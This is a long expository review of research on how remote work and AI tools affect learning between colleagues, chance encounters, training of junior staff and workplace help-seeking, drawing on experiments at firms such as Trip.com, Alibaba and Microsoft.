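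Brucks and Levav think that video calls narrow people's thinking by narrowing where they look. It seems rude to look away during a call, so people fix their eyes on the screen. The laboratory rooms contained odd objects, including a bowl of lemons and a poster of a skeleton, and participants who noticed more of their surroundings tended to have more ideas. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the difference between video and in-person work has little to do with the other person. Brucks has suggested turning the camera off.

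The pairs on video were at least as good at picking the best of their ideas. In the company experiment, according to Scientific American's *Brainstorming on Zoom Hampers Creativity*, pairs who met in person did not submit better final ideas. Brian Uzzi, a leadership professor who reviewed the study, argues that skill at choosing is only useful with strong options to choose from. That's reasonable in general, but here the in-person pairs had more ideas to choose from and still didn't submit a better one.

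Whether the extra ideas justify meeting in person also depends on cost. If an hour by video costs a firm $100 and the same hour in person costs $300 including travel, then 100 ideas by video cost $1 each and 115 ideas in person cost $2.61 each. A 15% advantage is enough to justify meeting in person when colleagues work in the same building, but rarely when they would have to fly.

Researchers may work on an idea for years, unlike randomly paired partners in a brainstorming session. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) compared research teams whose members all worked in one city with teams spread over two or more, using 20 million scientific papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020.

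They measured how *disruptive* each piece of work was on a scale from −1 to 1. Work scores above zero if later papers cite it without citing the older work it drew on, because it seems to have replaced that older work. It scores below zero if later papers mostly cite both, because it has extended the older work. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96, and the 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017.

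Among papers by teams in a single city, 28% scored above zero, compared with 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents the figures were 67% and 55%. But distant teams differ from local ones in other ways too. For example, they may be bigger, and they became common only recently. When Lin and colleagues allow for such differences and compare work by the same people, the gap shrinks by about six-sevenths, to 20.4% against 19.5% for papers and 58.2% against 56.5% for patents.

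The remaining effect of distance is real but small. Lin and colleagues present distance as part of the reason new ideas have become harder to find, even though there are more researchers and they are better connected. But on the smaller estimates, the share of disruptive work would have fallen by only 3% or 4% if every local team in the world had become a distant one. Distant teams' work is also cited more on average, so even if it is less original, it isn't less useful.

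Lin and colleagues collected 89,575 statements of each author's contribution from four journals. The same scientists helped to conceive the research in 63% of cases when their co-authors were local and 51% when they weren't. They performed experiments about equally often in both cases (42% and 43%). This fits the idea that early discussions depend on tacit knowledge, while later work depends on codified knowledge.

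The pattern could also have a more ordinary explanation. For example, a team in Leeds might design a study, find that it needs a measurement only a laboratory in Osaka can make, and add the Osaka scientist as an author. She would have had no part in conceiving the study because she joined after it was designed, not because she was far away. Controlling for field, period and team size doesn't rule out this possibility.

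Distance also affected who helped conceive the research. In local teams, two authors were equally likely to conceive it together (34%) whether or not one had far more citations. In distant teams, the chance fell from 33% for authors with the same number of citations to 23% where one had ten thousand times as many as the other. Some of the local pairs are presumably students and their supervisors, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. That may be much of the value of working in the same place, since many students get a say in what to study because their supervisor is nearby.

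### Ties between groups

Feedback passes between teammates who would talk anyway, but sharing a room also puts people near others they have no particular reason to call.

Yang and colleagues studied how remote work affected collaboration among about 61,000 US Microsoft employees from December 2019 to June 2020 (Scimex, *How has working from home changed the workplace?*). Some employees already worked from home, which let the researchers separate the effects of remote work from the pandemic's other effects. Remote work reduced the share of collaboration time that employees spent with people in other groups by about 25%. Groups became more tightly connected internally, and employees added fewer new collaborators and dropped fewer old ones.

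Remote work also cut total time in meetings and calls by 5%. Meetings did increase in 2020, but Yang and colleagues attribute that to the pandemic, not to working from home. People who worked remotely sent more emails and instant messages instead, which they think make complicated information harder to convey. They also found that people's habits changed about as much because their colleagues had gone home as because they had gone home themselves, much like the retailer's problem with one distant teammate.

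They did not measure whether the lost contacts were valuable. Six months is too short for that, and some cross-group meetings are a waste of time. Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, got closer by studying whether knowledge passes between firms when their employees happen to meet. They used smartphone location data from Silicon Valley between September 2016 and November 2017. They counted a phone as a worker at a firm if it spent enough time in the firm's building, which gave them about 51,500 workers in the month with the most data. Two workers counted as meeting if their phones were in the same place at the same time. The researchers measured the flow of knowledge by how often one firm's patents cited another's.

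Firms whose workers met more cited each other more, but people arrange to meet those they want to learn from. To isolate meetings that happened for other reasons, Atkin and colleagues used an instrument, as Ioannides and colleagues had done for telephone lines. Suppose a chip designer is next door to an insurance office, and a battery company across the valley is next door to a dental supplier. Insurers and dental suppliers have nothing to learn from each other, so if their staff often end up in the same places, it must be because of where the roads, homes and cafés are. The chip and battery engineers face the same roads and cafés, so they probably run into each other often too, whether or not they want to.

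Using only this kind of variation, they estimate that removing a quarter of all the meetings would reduce patent citations between the firms by about 8%. If a quarter of office workers stayed at home, meetings would fall by 17% and citations by 5.2%. The effect did not differ between meetings during working hours and at other times, which they take as evidence that it comes from chance encounters and not from planned ones.

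Two phones in the same café don't prove that their owners talked, and a citation is a rough sign that somebody learned something. Silicon Valley is also famous for informal exchange between firms, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere. Still, nobody plans these meetings, and nobody would notice losing them. A worker who stops going to an office notices that she no longer sees her team, but not that she never met the stranger from another firm who would have been in the queue for coffee.

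Chance encounters depend on people already living near each other. In *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* (2020), Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé studied how cheaper travel affected collaboration between scientists who lived far apart. Between 1993 and 2012, the low-cost carrier Southwest Airlines opened new routes across the United States. The researchers used a directory of more than 20,000 academics, mostly chemists, and counted joint papers between universities before and after Southwest connected them. Collaborations rose by between 30% and 110%, depending on the method. The NBER's *More Affordable Travel Alters Chemistry of Collaborations* (2018) gives a figure of about 50%.

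The new projects were also more novel, and more of them combined different subfields. Good scientists in weaker departments, who had few suitable partners nearby, benefited most. Women did not seem to benefit.

Email became universal during these years, so chemists in different states could write to each other for almost nothing. Cheaper flights still led to many more joint papers, which is hard to explain if email was replacing visits. A more plausible explanation is that chemists need to visit each other a few times before a long collaboration by email can work, so once messages are free, airfare is what limits collaboration.

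### Routine output

The losses described so far concern teaching, thinking and getting to know people. When a competent person can do the work alone, there is much less evidence that sharing a room helps, and it may hinder the work. The retailer's senior engineers produced more code once their juniors weren't sitting next to them.

*Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) reports the best experiment on this. Trip.com, a large Chinese travel company, ran it on 1,612 graduate employees in engineering, marketing and finance. For six months from August 2021, the company let those with odd-numbered birthdays work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while those with even-numbered birthdays came into the office all week.

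In Trip.com's experiment with hybrid work, about 7.2% of the office group quit, against 4.8% of the hybrid group. The groups' performance reviews over two years showed no difference, and the results are precise enough to rule out a gap of more than about 0.15 of a letter grade. Hybrid staff were promoted about as often as office staff, and the engineers in each group wrote about as many lines of code. Managers had expected hybrid work to reduce productivity by 2.6%, but afterwards they thought it had raised productivity by 1%. Trip.com estimated that each resignation cost it about $20,000, and it extended the hybrid policy to everyone.

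This result doesn't necessarily contradict the retailer's, because the two studies covered different kinds of workers and measured different outcomes. Trip.com excluded interns and new recruits on probation because it thought they especially needed to learn on site. The people in its trial had been at the company for 6.4 years on average, compared with 1.4 years for the retailer's engineers. Lines of code also measure how much people write, and at the retailer, working in the same room improved the quality of code while reducing the quantity.

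The hybrid staff also gave up very little office time. They could work from home two days a week but mostly did so for one, usually Friday. Bloom and colleagues aren't sure whether the results would hold with one office day a week or fewer. Trip.com's experiment found no harm from dropping the least valuable day of contact, but it doesn't show what the remaining four are worth.

The design might also hide a loss. Because the company split people by birthday, staff who came in every day had empty desks around them on Fridays. If one absent teammate reduces feedback among everyone else, as at the retailer, then both groups lost some feedback and comparing them would not reveal it. Bloom and colleagues checked whether people did worse when their manager was in the hybrid group, and found no sign of it.

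Research on people who work entirely from home is more mixed. Bloom and colleagues describe its results for productivity as often negative, but much of it covers call centres, data entry and helpdesks. Emanuel and colleagues reviewed a similar literature and found that remote work tends to increase the quantity of work when workers are experienced and reduce its quality when they are not. That would explain why firms and researchers can look at good evidence and disagree about whether offices are worth having, since the answer depends on how many beginners a firm employs and how long people wait before measuring the effects.

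### When the adviser is not a person

A member of Lin, Frey and Wu's team said in a University of Oxford statement that people had expected the personal computer and the internet to supercharge innovation, as they now expect of AI, and that a purely technological solution is unlikely. The evidence on remote work is a good guide to AI that helps distant people work together, such as software that translates or summarises their calls. It suggests that working in the same room would keep much of its value even with such tools, especially for beginners and for people in different groups.

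Evidence from remote work is a much worse guide to AI that gives the advice itself, because remote work moved the adviser further away but didn't replace her. Several of the problems that the researchers measured arose only because the adviser was human. The retailer's senior engineers lost time when they reviewed a junior's code, and an AI reviewer would take none of their time. Juniors asked fewer questions from home, apparently because asking felt less comfortable, and they may not mind asking a machine the same question repeatedly.

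Having a colleague there to ask also helps people learn about each other. A senior engineer who reviews a junior's code finds out how good the junior is, and may remember it when a better job comes up. The junior finds out whom to ask next time. Comments from an AI might improve the code just as much, but neither engineer would learn this about the other.

At the retailer, engineers who sat with their teams received about ten comments on each change, and those on split teams received about eight. The feedback records end in December 2020, before AI coding assistants were in common use, so junior engineers could not turn to one when their teammates commented less. No study of remote work can show how much the two extra comments would help someone who already had twenty from an AI.

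## Whether AI can pass on know-how that people learn from each other

An AI can write a junior engineer as many comments as she wants, but it replaces her senior colleagues only if it has their knowledge, much of which isn't in any manual.

### Why novices have needed to be nearby

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, without being able to explain how. Economists got the idea of tacit knowledge from him.

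A lot of skill at work is hard to write down. In technical support, the best agents ask more questions before they offer a solution, so that they don't spend half an hour fixing the wrong problem. A manager can put that in a sentence, but it is much harder to spell out which question to ask a flustered shop owner whose payroll has failed, or when to stop asking. At the software firm that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied in *Generative AI at Work*, managers who coached agents often just told them that their chats took too long, without explaining how a better agent would have handled them.

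A novice therefore had to watch a skilled worker, try the task herself and have someone correct her, which was easiest in the same room. Employers have long wanted a way around this. The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026) describes how the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor sent managers into American factories in the early 20th century with stopwatches and notebooks to record what workers knew. But the managers could record only what they could put into words.

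Working near skilled people isn't always enough to learn from them. *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which some sales agents at a call centre had short meetings with a randomly chosen partner to talk about how they sold. Their average sales rose by more than 15%, and the gain lasted for at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. It was largest for agents whose partner was a high performer. Bonuses for pairs that increased their combined sales raised sales only while the bonuses lasted. The agents could have asked each other for advice before the experiment, but mostly they hadn't.

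### How a tool learns what experts can't explain

An ordinary computer program follows rules that somebody has written, so it can't do a task that nobody can explain. Machine learning infers patterns from examples, so experts don't have to explain how they do the task. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI turns much tacit and local knowledge into something a firm can store and copy. They expect this to move control towards headquarters.

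To build the support tool, an AI company trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 on the firm's records of customer chats, which included how long each chat took and whether the agent solved the problem. It gave extra weight to chats handled by top agents, then trained the model further to favour empathetic replies and avoid unprofessional ones. When a new customer wrote in, the tool read the conversation and suggested a reply or a link to a technical document. The agent could send the suggestion, change it or ignore it. If the tool had too few past examples of a problem, it suggested nothing.

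### Support agents with and without the tool

Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, as the firm introduced the tool in late 2020 and early 2021. Agents who got it solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth solved no more than before and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents who had the tool and two months' experience did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience.

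The firm assigned the tool at random only in a pilot with about 50 agents, which gave similar results. But in the wider rollout, agents on the same team got it at different times, mostly because the AI company had only two trainers, so the comparison is fairly good.

Some of the improvement seems to have come from learning. When the tool crashed, agents who had used it still finished chats faster than they had before they first got it. The gain grew with the months they had used it, and it appeared only among agents who had followed its suggestions closely. Outages were rare, so these estimates are noisy. They also measure speed, and an agent can get faster without understanding the problem any better.

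The tool saved the most time on moderately rare problems, about 14%, compared with 10% on the most common ones and 11% on the rarest. Agents already knew how to handle common problems such as password resets, and the tool had too little data on the rarest ones. A moderately rare problem may be new to one agent, but a coworker in the building has probably seen it. People take such problems to colleagues, so the larger time savings there suggest that AI could replace some in-person help. Goff, who reviews research on how cities scale, similarly interprets the study as a knowledge spillover from experienced to new workers without contact between them.

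The study doesn't show that the tool replaced any human teaching, though. Managers had been coaching every agent once a week, and the paper doesn't report whether that changed or whether agents asked each other for help less often.

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a larger, properly randomized test. For four weeks in early 2024, the Chinese company Alibaba gave an AI assistant to about half of 5,940 customer service agents, all in their first year. Agents with access identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter. Customers rated them 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back within three days with the same problem didn't change. Ni and colleagues think this is because Alibaba's rules limit what agents may offer, even when they have better advice.

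The worst-rated fifth of agents gained 0.81 points and the best-rated fifth lost 0.28. The top agents' customers were also slightly more likely to come back. When these agents used the assistant, they spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly.

This matches the earlier study, but the gain for the worst agents is suspiciously large. Their average rating rose from 2.18 to 2.98, and the assistant's estimated effect accounts for the entire rise. People picked out for a bad month usually do better the next month anyway, and these were new agents who should have been improving, so some of the narrowing gap may be ordinary rebound. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for rebound in their own data and found little sign of it.

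In late 2023, 84% of Alibaba's service agents worked entirely from home. In the studies of office closures, new remote workers lost the most feedback. An assistant that passes on a little know-how is worth more to people who have no colleagues beside them.

### Know-how that nobody recorded

Customer support suits this method almost perfectly because all the work happens in text, the firm keeps the text, and it knows within the hour whether the agent succeeded. The economist Luis Garicano, quoted by Marginal Revolution in *Luis Garicano career advice* (2026), describes the opposite case. The head of engineering at a manufacturing plant decides whom to hire, which machines to buy and where to put them, and negotiates all of this with the workers and her bosses. Garicano thinks AI makes codified knowledge cheap, but not this kind of local knowledge.

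Local knowledge can be recorded, however. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could gather what people on the spot know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that a shopkeeper may once have known better than any distant executive which customer was loyal to peppermint ice cream, but now that tills keep records, Walmart's sales data can show it. By the same logic, AI could learn what the plant engineer knows if someone recorded her negotiations.

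Employers are now recording much more. In April 2026, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), Meta told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screens, because its models need examples of how people use computers. Staff couldn't opt out on a work laptop. Accounts differ on whether Meta has trained a model on the recordings. The Irish Times' *Do we really want to make everything we do at work readable* (2026) describes growing pressure on staff to communicate, including in meetings, in ways that let AI collect what they say. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that start-ups also pay professionals to teach their jobs to AI models.

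Skilled people also leave records just by using AI. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) models a firm whose senior staff gradually codify their own tacit tasks by working with AI every day. In the model, a junior with AI can do half of the firm's tasks in 2022 and 57% by 2035, or 70% if the firm captures what its seniors do. These figures are model outputs, not measurements. The paper adds that the junior does the extra tasks without having the skill.

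More than 1,800 Meta employees signed a petition against the recording. *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* (Michelle, 2026) reports that some workers now withhold what they know even from colleagues, because they fear the company will train AI on it. Fear of AI may therefore reduce teaching between people before AI can replace it. It could also move that teaching to places without microphones, which would give people a new reason to meet in person.

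More observation weakens this limit a great deal for computer work, but much less for work with hands, machines or angry groups. Observation also helps less when results take a long time to appear. The support tool could learn from the best agents because the firm could identify them. Nobody knows for years whether the plant engineer put the machines in the right place, and by then many other things have affected the result.

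### Know-how that changes faster than the records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a firm with a fairly stable product. They note that where products change quickly, a model trained on past chats might hold back learning by recommending outdated practices. Top agents also followed the suggestions more over time, although this slightly lowered the quality of their work. If they stop coming up with their own answers, the model has less to learn from. Agents who got later versions of the tool gained about as much as agents who got earlier ones, so the tool had not become less helpful yet.

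This is probably the weakest of the limits now. Suppose a support agent works out the fix for a new bug one morning. In the old system, her colleagues would hear about it if they sat near her, or else at that week's coaching session. A current AI agent that can search the firm's chats could suggest the fix to everybody a few minutes later, without anyone retraining the model. A person still has to solve the problem first, at least until AI can do that too, but her colleagues no longer have to be near her to learn the fix.

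### Judgment that people learn by being wrong

Good editors and surgeons have usually spent years making mistakes that someone more skilled pointed out. Whether AI can take over the job of correcting novices depends partly on the AI, which can learn from recorded corrections just as the support tool learned from chats. The harder question is whether novices still develop judgment when good answers are always available.

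In the best-known test, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software developers to learn a programming library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then quizzed everyone without AI. According to Anthropic, which published the research, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter, though some reports call it "17% lower". The gap was largest on debugging, or finding out why code is wrong. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either.

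InfoQ (2026) reports that developers who asked the AI conceptual questions scored 65% or more, about as well as those without AI, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have been more eager to learn in the first place.

Larger experiments on simpler tasks had similar results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people did maths or reading exercises. Those with AI did better at first, but when they lost access after only 10 to 15 minutes of help, their performance dropped sharply and they gave up more easily. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used logic puzzles and found that people asked for help more when help cost less. Their learning depended more on how much of the reasoning they did themselves than on how often they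 asked.

That last result suggests that human teachers have an odd advantage. Asking a colleague is slightly embarrassing and uses up her time, so most people try the problem first. The studies of remote work counted unasked questions as a loss, which they often are, but some of the reluctance to ask may have been useful.

These results are hard to reconcile with the finding that support agents kept their gains during outages. But the agents used the tool for months and saw how customers reacted to each suggestion they sent, while the developers had a single session. The studies also tested different things, since a person can learn what tends to work without being able to tell why something has failed.

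Letting AI watch experts more closely doesn't remove this limit. An AI that has observed thousands of experts gives better answers, which makes novices even more tempted to skip trying the task themselves.

### How juniors pay for their training

All this assumes that firms still employ novices. Training costs a firm money, and once a junior has learned something valuable, she can take it to a competitor. Juniors usually cover the cost by doing routine work for less than it is worth while they learn. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate loses the work that covered the cost of her training.

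Garicano and Luis Rayo, an economist at Northwestern University, model this bargain in *Training in the Age of AI*. AI raises the floor, the least a junior must produce to be useful to the firm, because a junior who produces less than AI alone is of no use. It can also raise the ceiling, because a fully trained lawyer may produce much more with AI than without it. According to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), training is certain to remain worthwhile if the ceiling is more than *e* (about 2.718) times the floor.

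A simplified version of the algebra shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a junior produces *s* a year when she starts and *G* a year when fully trained, and she and the firm both discount the future at a rate *r*. To keep things simple, she works for nothing until she is trained. She stays only if the next lesson is worth waiting for, so the firm has to teach her fast enough that her output grows at the rate *r*. Training then takes ln(G/s)/r years. Her output grows exactly as fast as the firm discounts it, so each year of her work is worth *s* to the firm when it hires her. Its total gain is

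s × ln(G/s) / r

which is largest when *s* is G/e, or about 37% of full output. If she starts lower, each year brings in less. If she starts higher, there are fewer years before she is trained and can leave. An AI that produces less than G/e by itself therefore doesn't get in the way, while a better one forces the firm to start her higher than it would like.

With *r* at 20% a year, the numbers for an imaginary law firm are:

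| AI alone produces | Trained lawyer with AI produces | Length of training | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $300,000 | 5 years | $552,000 |
| $200,000 | $300,000 | 2 years | $405,000 |
| $270,000 | $300,000 | 6 months | $142,000 |
| $200,000 | $600,000 | 5 years | $1,104,000 |

The gain has to cover the partners' time and the other costs of training, so the firm in the third row may well hire nobody. In this model, AI threatens apprenticeship if it closes the gap between an untrained person with AI and a fully trained person with AI, but not if it only does the junior's first tasks well.

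In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) estimates how much economic growth could slow if automation leaves beginners with fewer chances to learn from experts. In his model, firms automate too much entry-level work because today's experts get the savings and later generations bear the cost. Automating 5% of entry-level tasks would lower annual American growth per person by about 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% would lower it by 0.35. He says this isn't a forecast. The estimate assumes that about two-thirds of growth comes from people passing on tacit knowledge, and it leaves out any contribution AI makes to new ideas, which is a big omission when AI companies already use agents for research.

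*Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations* (Friebel, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 16% decline in early-career hiring in fields exposed to AI, with steady demand for senior staff, and a study of 62 million American workers' résumés that found the same pattern. Early-career employment also fell in Denmark, but the firms that adopted AI mostly reorganized tasks and didn't cut staff, so it is less clear that AI caused the decline. Remote work is a rival explanation, since Emanuel and colleagues attribute most of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates to it.

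A fall in junior hiring also doesn't have to mean fewer experts later. Suppose a firm needs ten new senior people a year and juniors take four years to train. It needs about 40 juniors. If AI helps them learn in two years, the firm needs only 20 to get the same ten seniors. Of the AI effects that Friebel and colleagues model, only faster learning permanently lowers the ratio of juniors to seniors. When AI just makes people more productive, firms in the model freeze junior hiring for a while, run short of seniors, and then hire a lot of juniors again. The people who finished their studies during the freeze are a "lost cohort". In both cases, fewer juniors work near an expert for a time, no matter how valuable an hour with one is.

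Experts may lose skills as well. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) discusses a study of experienced doctors who looked for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found growths in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it, down from 28.4% before. The review calls this evidence contested because the study was observational and an earlier randomized trial had found that the same type of AI didn't improve detection.

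### Whether AI can be the teacher

AI may be able to teach juniors itself. The best evidence is the support agents who learned in two months what had taken others six, and the developers who asked conceptual questions also did fine. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found that people kept some of their gains when they lost access to AI, and that having used it did no harm. But the follow-up came immediately afterwards and asked about the same problem, so it is weak evidence of lasting skill.

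How much people learn from an AI tool depends heavily on its design. The logic-puzzle study suggests tools that ask for an attempt first, delay their help or give partial hints. Such tools are easy to build, but an employer who wants the work finished today would rather have one that gives the answer. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models this choice for a firm whose AI is better than its worker. If the firm keeps her in practice, it loses output now, and she may later take the skill elsewhere. Ide reaches a similar conclusion about workers, who have less reason to learn by doing now if they expect AI to advise them later.

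Another option is to change what beginners do. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) sketches a career in which a call-centre recruit moves from handling calls to judging the quality of conversations and then to designing the AI's side of them, practising mostly on the AI's output. The paper leaves open whether firms will pay for this or simply hire fewer juniors. But supervising an AI means noticing when its work is wrong and finding out why, and the developers in Shen and Tamkin's study were worst at this after learning with AI. A recruit would probably have to learn it from someone who had done the job by hand, while such people are still available.

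## Whether people who use AI turn to colleagues less

A recruit can learn from an experienced colleague only if she asks. Asking also matters for people who are already good at their jobs. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* recounts how the researchers Kelley and Caplan set out in 1986 to learn why Bell Labs, then one of the world's most innovative laboratories, produced so many high performers. They found that the best people had built networks of colleagues with whom they swapped ideas and help, and were no cleverer than the rest.

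### Two ways AI could change who asks whom

AI may reduce contact between colleagues by answering questions they would otherwise have asked each other. An accountant who doesn't know how to treat an unusual lease asks the AI instead of a colleague who has handled leases for twenty years. She gets an answer at once, without looking ignorant or owing a favour. AI may also make people less patient with questions. An economist quoted in Axios' *AI is making the workplace lonelier* gets a little annoyed when someone asks him a simple question that a quick search could have answered. If enough of the accountant's colleagues feel that way, she may stop asking them even when she would rather hear the answer from a person.

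AI may also increase contact. It frees time, so an accountant who finishes her report a day early can spend that day with other people. And it can make her a better source of information. If she can now find any clause in the firm's old contracts within a minute, colleagues who never consulted her have a reason to start.

Both mechanisms can affect the same person, who then asks fewer questions and receives more. Across a whole firm, though, every question asked is also a question received, so if everyone asks fewer, the average person also receives fewer. Colleagues who have become better sources raise the total number of questions only if people ask them things they wouldn't have asked anyone before.

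### Where the saved time goes

In the largest experiment so far, AI saved people time, but they didn't spend noticeably more of it in video meetings. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half got Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in the programs they already used for email, documents and video meetings. It could summarise a chain of emails, draft a reply, or tell latecomers to a meeting what they had missed. Microsoft's software recorded how long people spent on each activity, but not what they wrote or said.

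The paper's May 2025 version reports that workers with access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, out of 11.7 hours before. That average includes many people who hardly used it. For those who used it in at least half of the weeks, Dillon and colleagues estimate a saving of 3.6 hours, or 31%. They attribute the whole effect to these regular users, so the estimate is too high if occasional users also saved time.

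Workers with Copilot spent less time on email but replied to about as many conversations as workers without it, roughly 13.5 a week. Time in video meetings, about 5.2 hours a week, rose by five minutes, which could be chance. The margin of error runs from roughly no change to an extra ten minutes, so the experiment is good evidence that Copilot did not reduce video meetings in its first months.

Dillon and colleagues think email changed and meetings did not because changing meetings takes coordination. A worker can change how she deals with her inbox without consulting anyone, but a weekly meeting gets shorter only if the others agree. For the median worker, only about 12% of close colleagues had Copilot. The half of workers with more such colleagues didn't change their meetings either, although on average only 37% of their close colleagues had it. Dillon and colleagues think this explanation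 is more likely than Copilot shortening some meetings while encouraging people to hold others, because the mix of meetings hardly changed.

If that explanation is right, AI should reduce questions between colleagues before it reduces meetings, because anyone can stop asking without telling the rest of the team. Organisations may take years to adjust. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, based on 2026 surveys, still reports that the benefits of AI are mostly in individual tasks and less in how workplaces run.

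Regular users spent less time on email and gained about four hours a week in stretches of at least half an hour without email. Dillon and colleagues call this concentration time, but the software recorded only that the worker had not opened an email. Half an hour spent having coffee with a colleague would also have counted. So AI may have led to more in-person conversation, and this experiment would not have detected it.

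Later surveys don't suggest a big change. Kemp (2026) reports in Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in how much they collaborate. Most workers also save little time with AI. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in summer 2026 and found that 55% of workers don't use AI regularly. About 9% of workers save eight hours a week or more, which makes up over half of all the hours saved. Time saved rises steeply with education, income and seniority. If freed time does lead to more contact, the extra conversations will mostly be among people who already had the best access to others.

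### Becoming someone whom others ask

*GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks* (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can increase contact between colleagues. The study covered 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. Randomly chosen teams got an AI assistant that drew on the firm's own knowledge, and the others worked as usual.

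After three months, employees with the assistant had become significantly more *central*, meaning better connected, in both the network of who worked with whom and the network of who shared knowledge with whom. In the simplest measure of centrality, someone who works with six of thirty colleagues scores 0.2, and someone who works with twelve scores 0.4. Employees with the assistant had more connections and exchanged knowledge more often.

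According to *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, another version of the same paper, technical support staff became more central as sources of knowledge than sales staff did, while sales staff had a larger increase in the number of projects they carried out. That fits the idea that AI makes people better sources. A support engineer already knows how the product behaves, and an assistant that can search the firm's records helps her explain it to a salesperson.

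The experiment provides stronger evidence that contact increased than it does about the cause. Both versions of the paper propose that AI makes people more valuable sources. One adds that AI frees time for collaboration, and the other that it acts as a translator and makes working together easier. An increase in centrality is consistent with all of these explanations.

People will only treat an AI user as a better source if they trust her, and they may not. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow et al.) reviews studies in which workers who use AI, or admit to it, strike others as lazier, less competent and less trustworthy. The software company Atlassian found that employees were less willing to recommend a colleague for a project if she had disclosed using AI, even when her work was just as good. An assistant provided by the employer may carry less of this stigma, since admitting to using it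 reveals little about the worker.

A further problem is that only some teams at the European firm had the assistant. Suppose twenty people each ask their colleagues five questions a week, and ten of them get an assistant. Those ten now ask only four questions each, but they have become the best people to ask, so they receive seven each. These numbers are invented:

| | Questions asked per person | Questions received per person | Total per person |
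|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the assistant | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Half have it: people with it | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Half have it: people without it | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Everybody has it | 4 | 4 | 8 |

In the middle rows, people with the assistant have more contact than before and much more than people without it. Yet the twenty people together ask only 90 questions, down from 100. Once everybody has the assistant, the total falls to 80, because nobody needs to ask a colleague what the assistant can tell them.

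Büchsenschuss and colleagues conclude that the network became denser, meaning that more of the possible connections between people existed. That would not happen in this example. But comparing teams with and without an assistant can't show what happens when the whole firm has one. The gain should last longest where people are good sources because of their own knowledge, which the assistant only helps them find or explain.

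### What people expect to do

Chow and colleagues asked 248 American office workers, recruited online, whether they would still go to a colleague after using AI. Each participant read ten short descriptions of a situation at work, such as preparing a presentation due the same day. In eight, the worker had used an AI for part of the task, and in the other two the worker had worked without AI. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they would value a particular colleague's feedback, whether they would seek it, and whether they would use it. The researchers averaged the three ratings into a help-seeking score and analysed 2,444 of these scores.

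Using AI lowered the score by 0.24 points on average, as if about one person in four had moved every answer down by one point. The effect depended on what the worker wanted from the colleague:

| What the worker wants | Change in help-seeking when she has used AI |
|---|---|
| New ideas | −0.41 |
| Feedback on a draft | −0.26 |
| Reassurance about her own view | −0.17 (could be chance) |
| Information | −0.12 (could be chance) |

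Information did not show the largest drop, even though looking things up is the most obvious use of AI. Participants were already less inclined to take such questions to a colleague, partly because they didn't want to bother anyone, so AI had fewer conversations to replace. For ideas, some participants trusted the AI more than their coworkers. Reassurance had the highest scores, and one participant explained that a colleague who had been through the same project could offer context and validation that an AI could not.

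The score combines how much people value help with how often they look for it, and the two can change separately. One participant said, "It's not that I wouldn't value the colleague assistance," but they would need it less. On that account, AI reduces the number of conversations and lowers the value only of those it replaces.

Whether the AI only assisted or did the whole task made no significant difference, but participants scored 0.31 points lower when they used it privately than in a shared workspace that colleagues could see. Half of the AI cases were private, so the two results together imply a drop of about 0.39 points for private use and about 0.09 for shared use. Participants said that in a shared workspace they wouldn't have to explain the problem from scratch, and that the colleague could see they had already tried to solve it.

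Chow and colleagues point out that in a shared workspace, it is easy to tag a coworker at the end of a long exchange with an AI and leave her to work out what the question is. If that happened often, she might start avoiding those requests.

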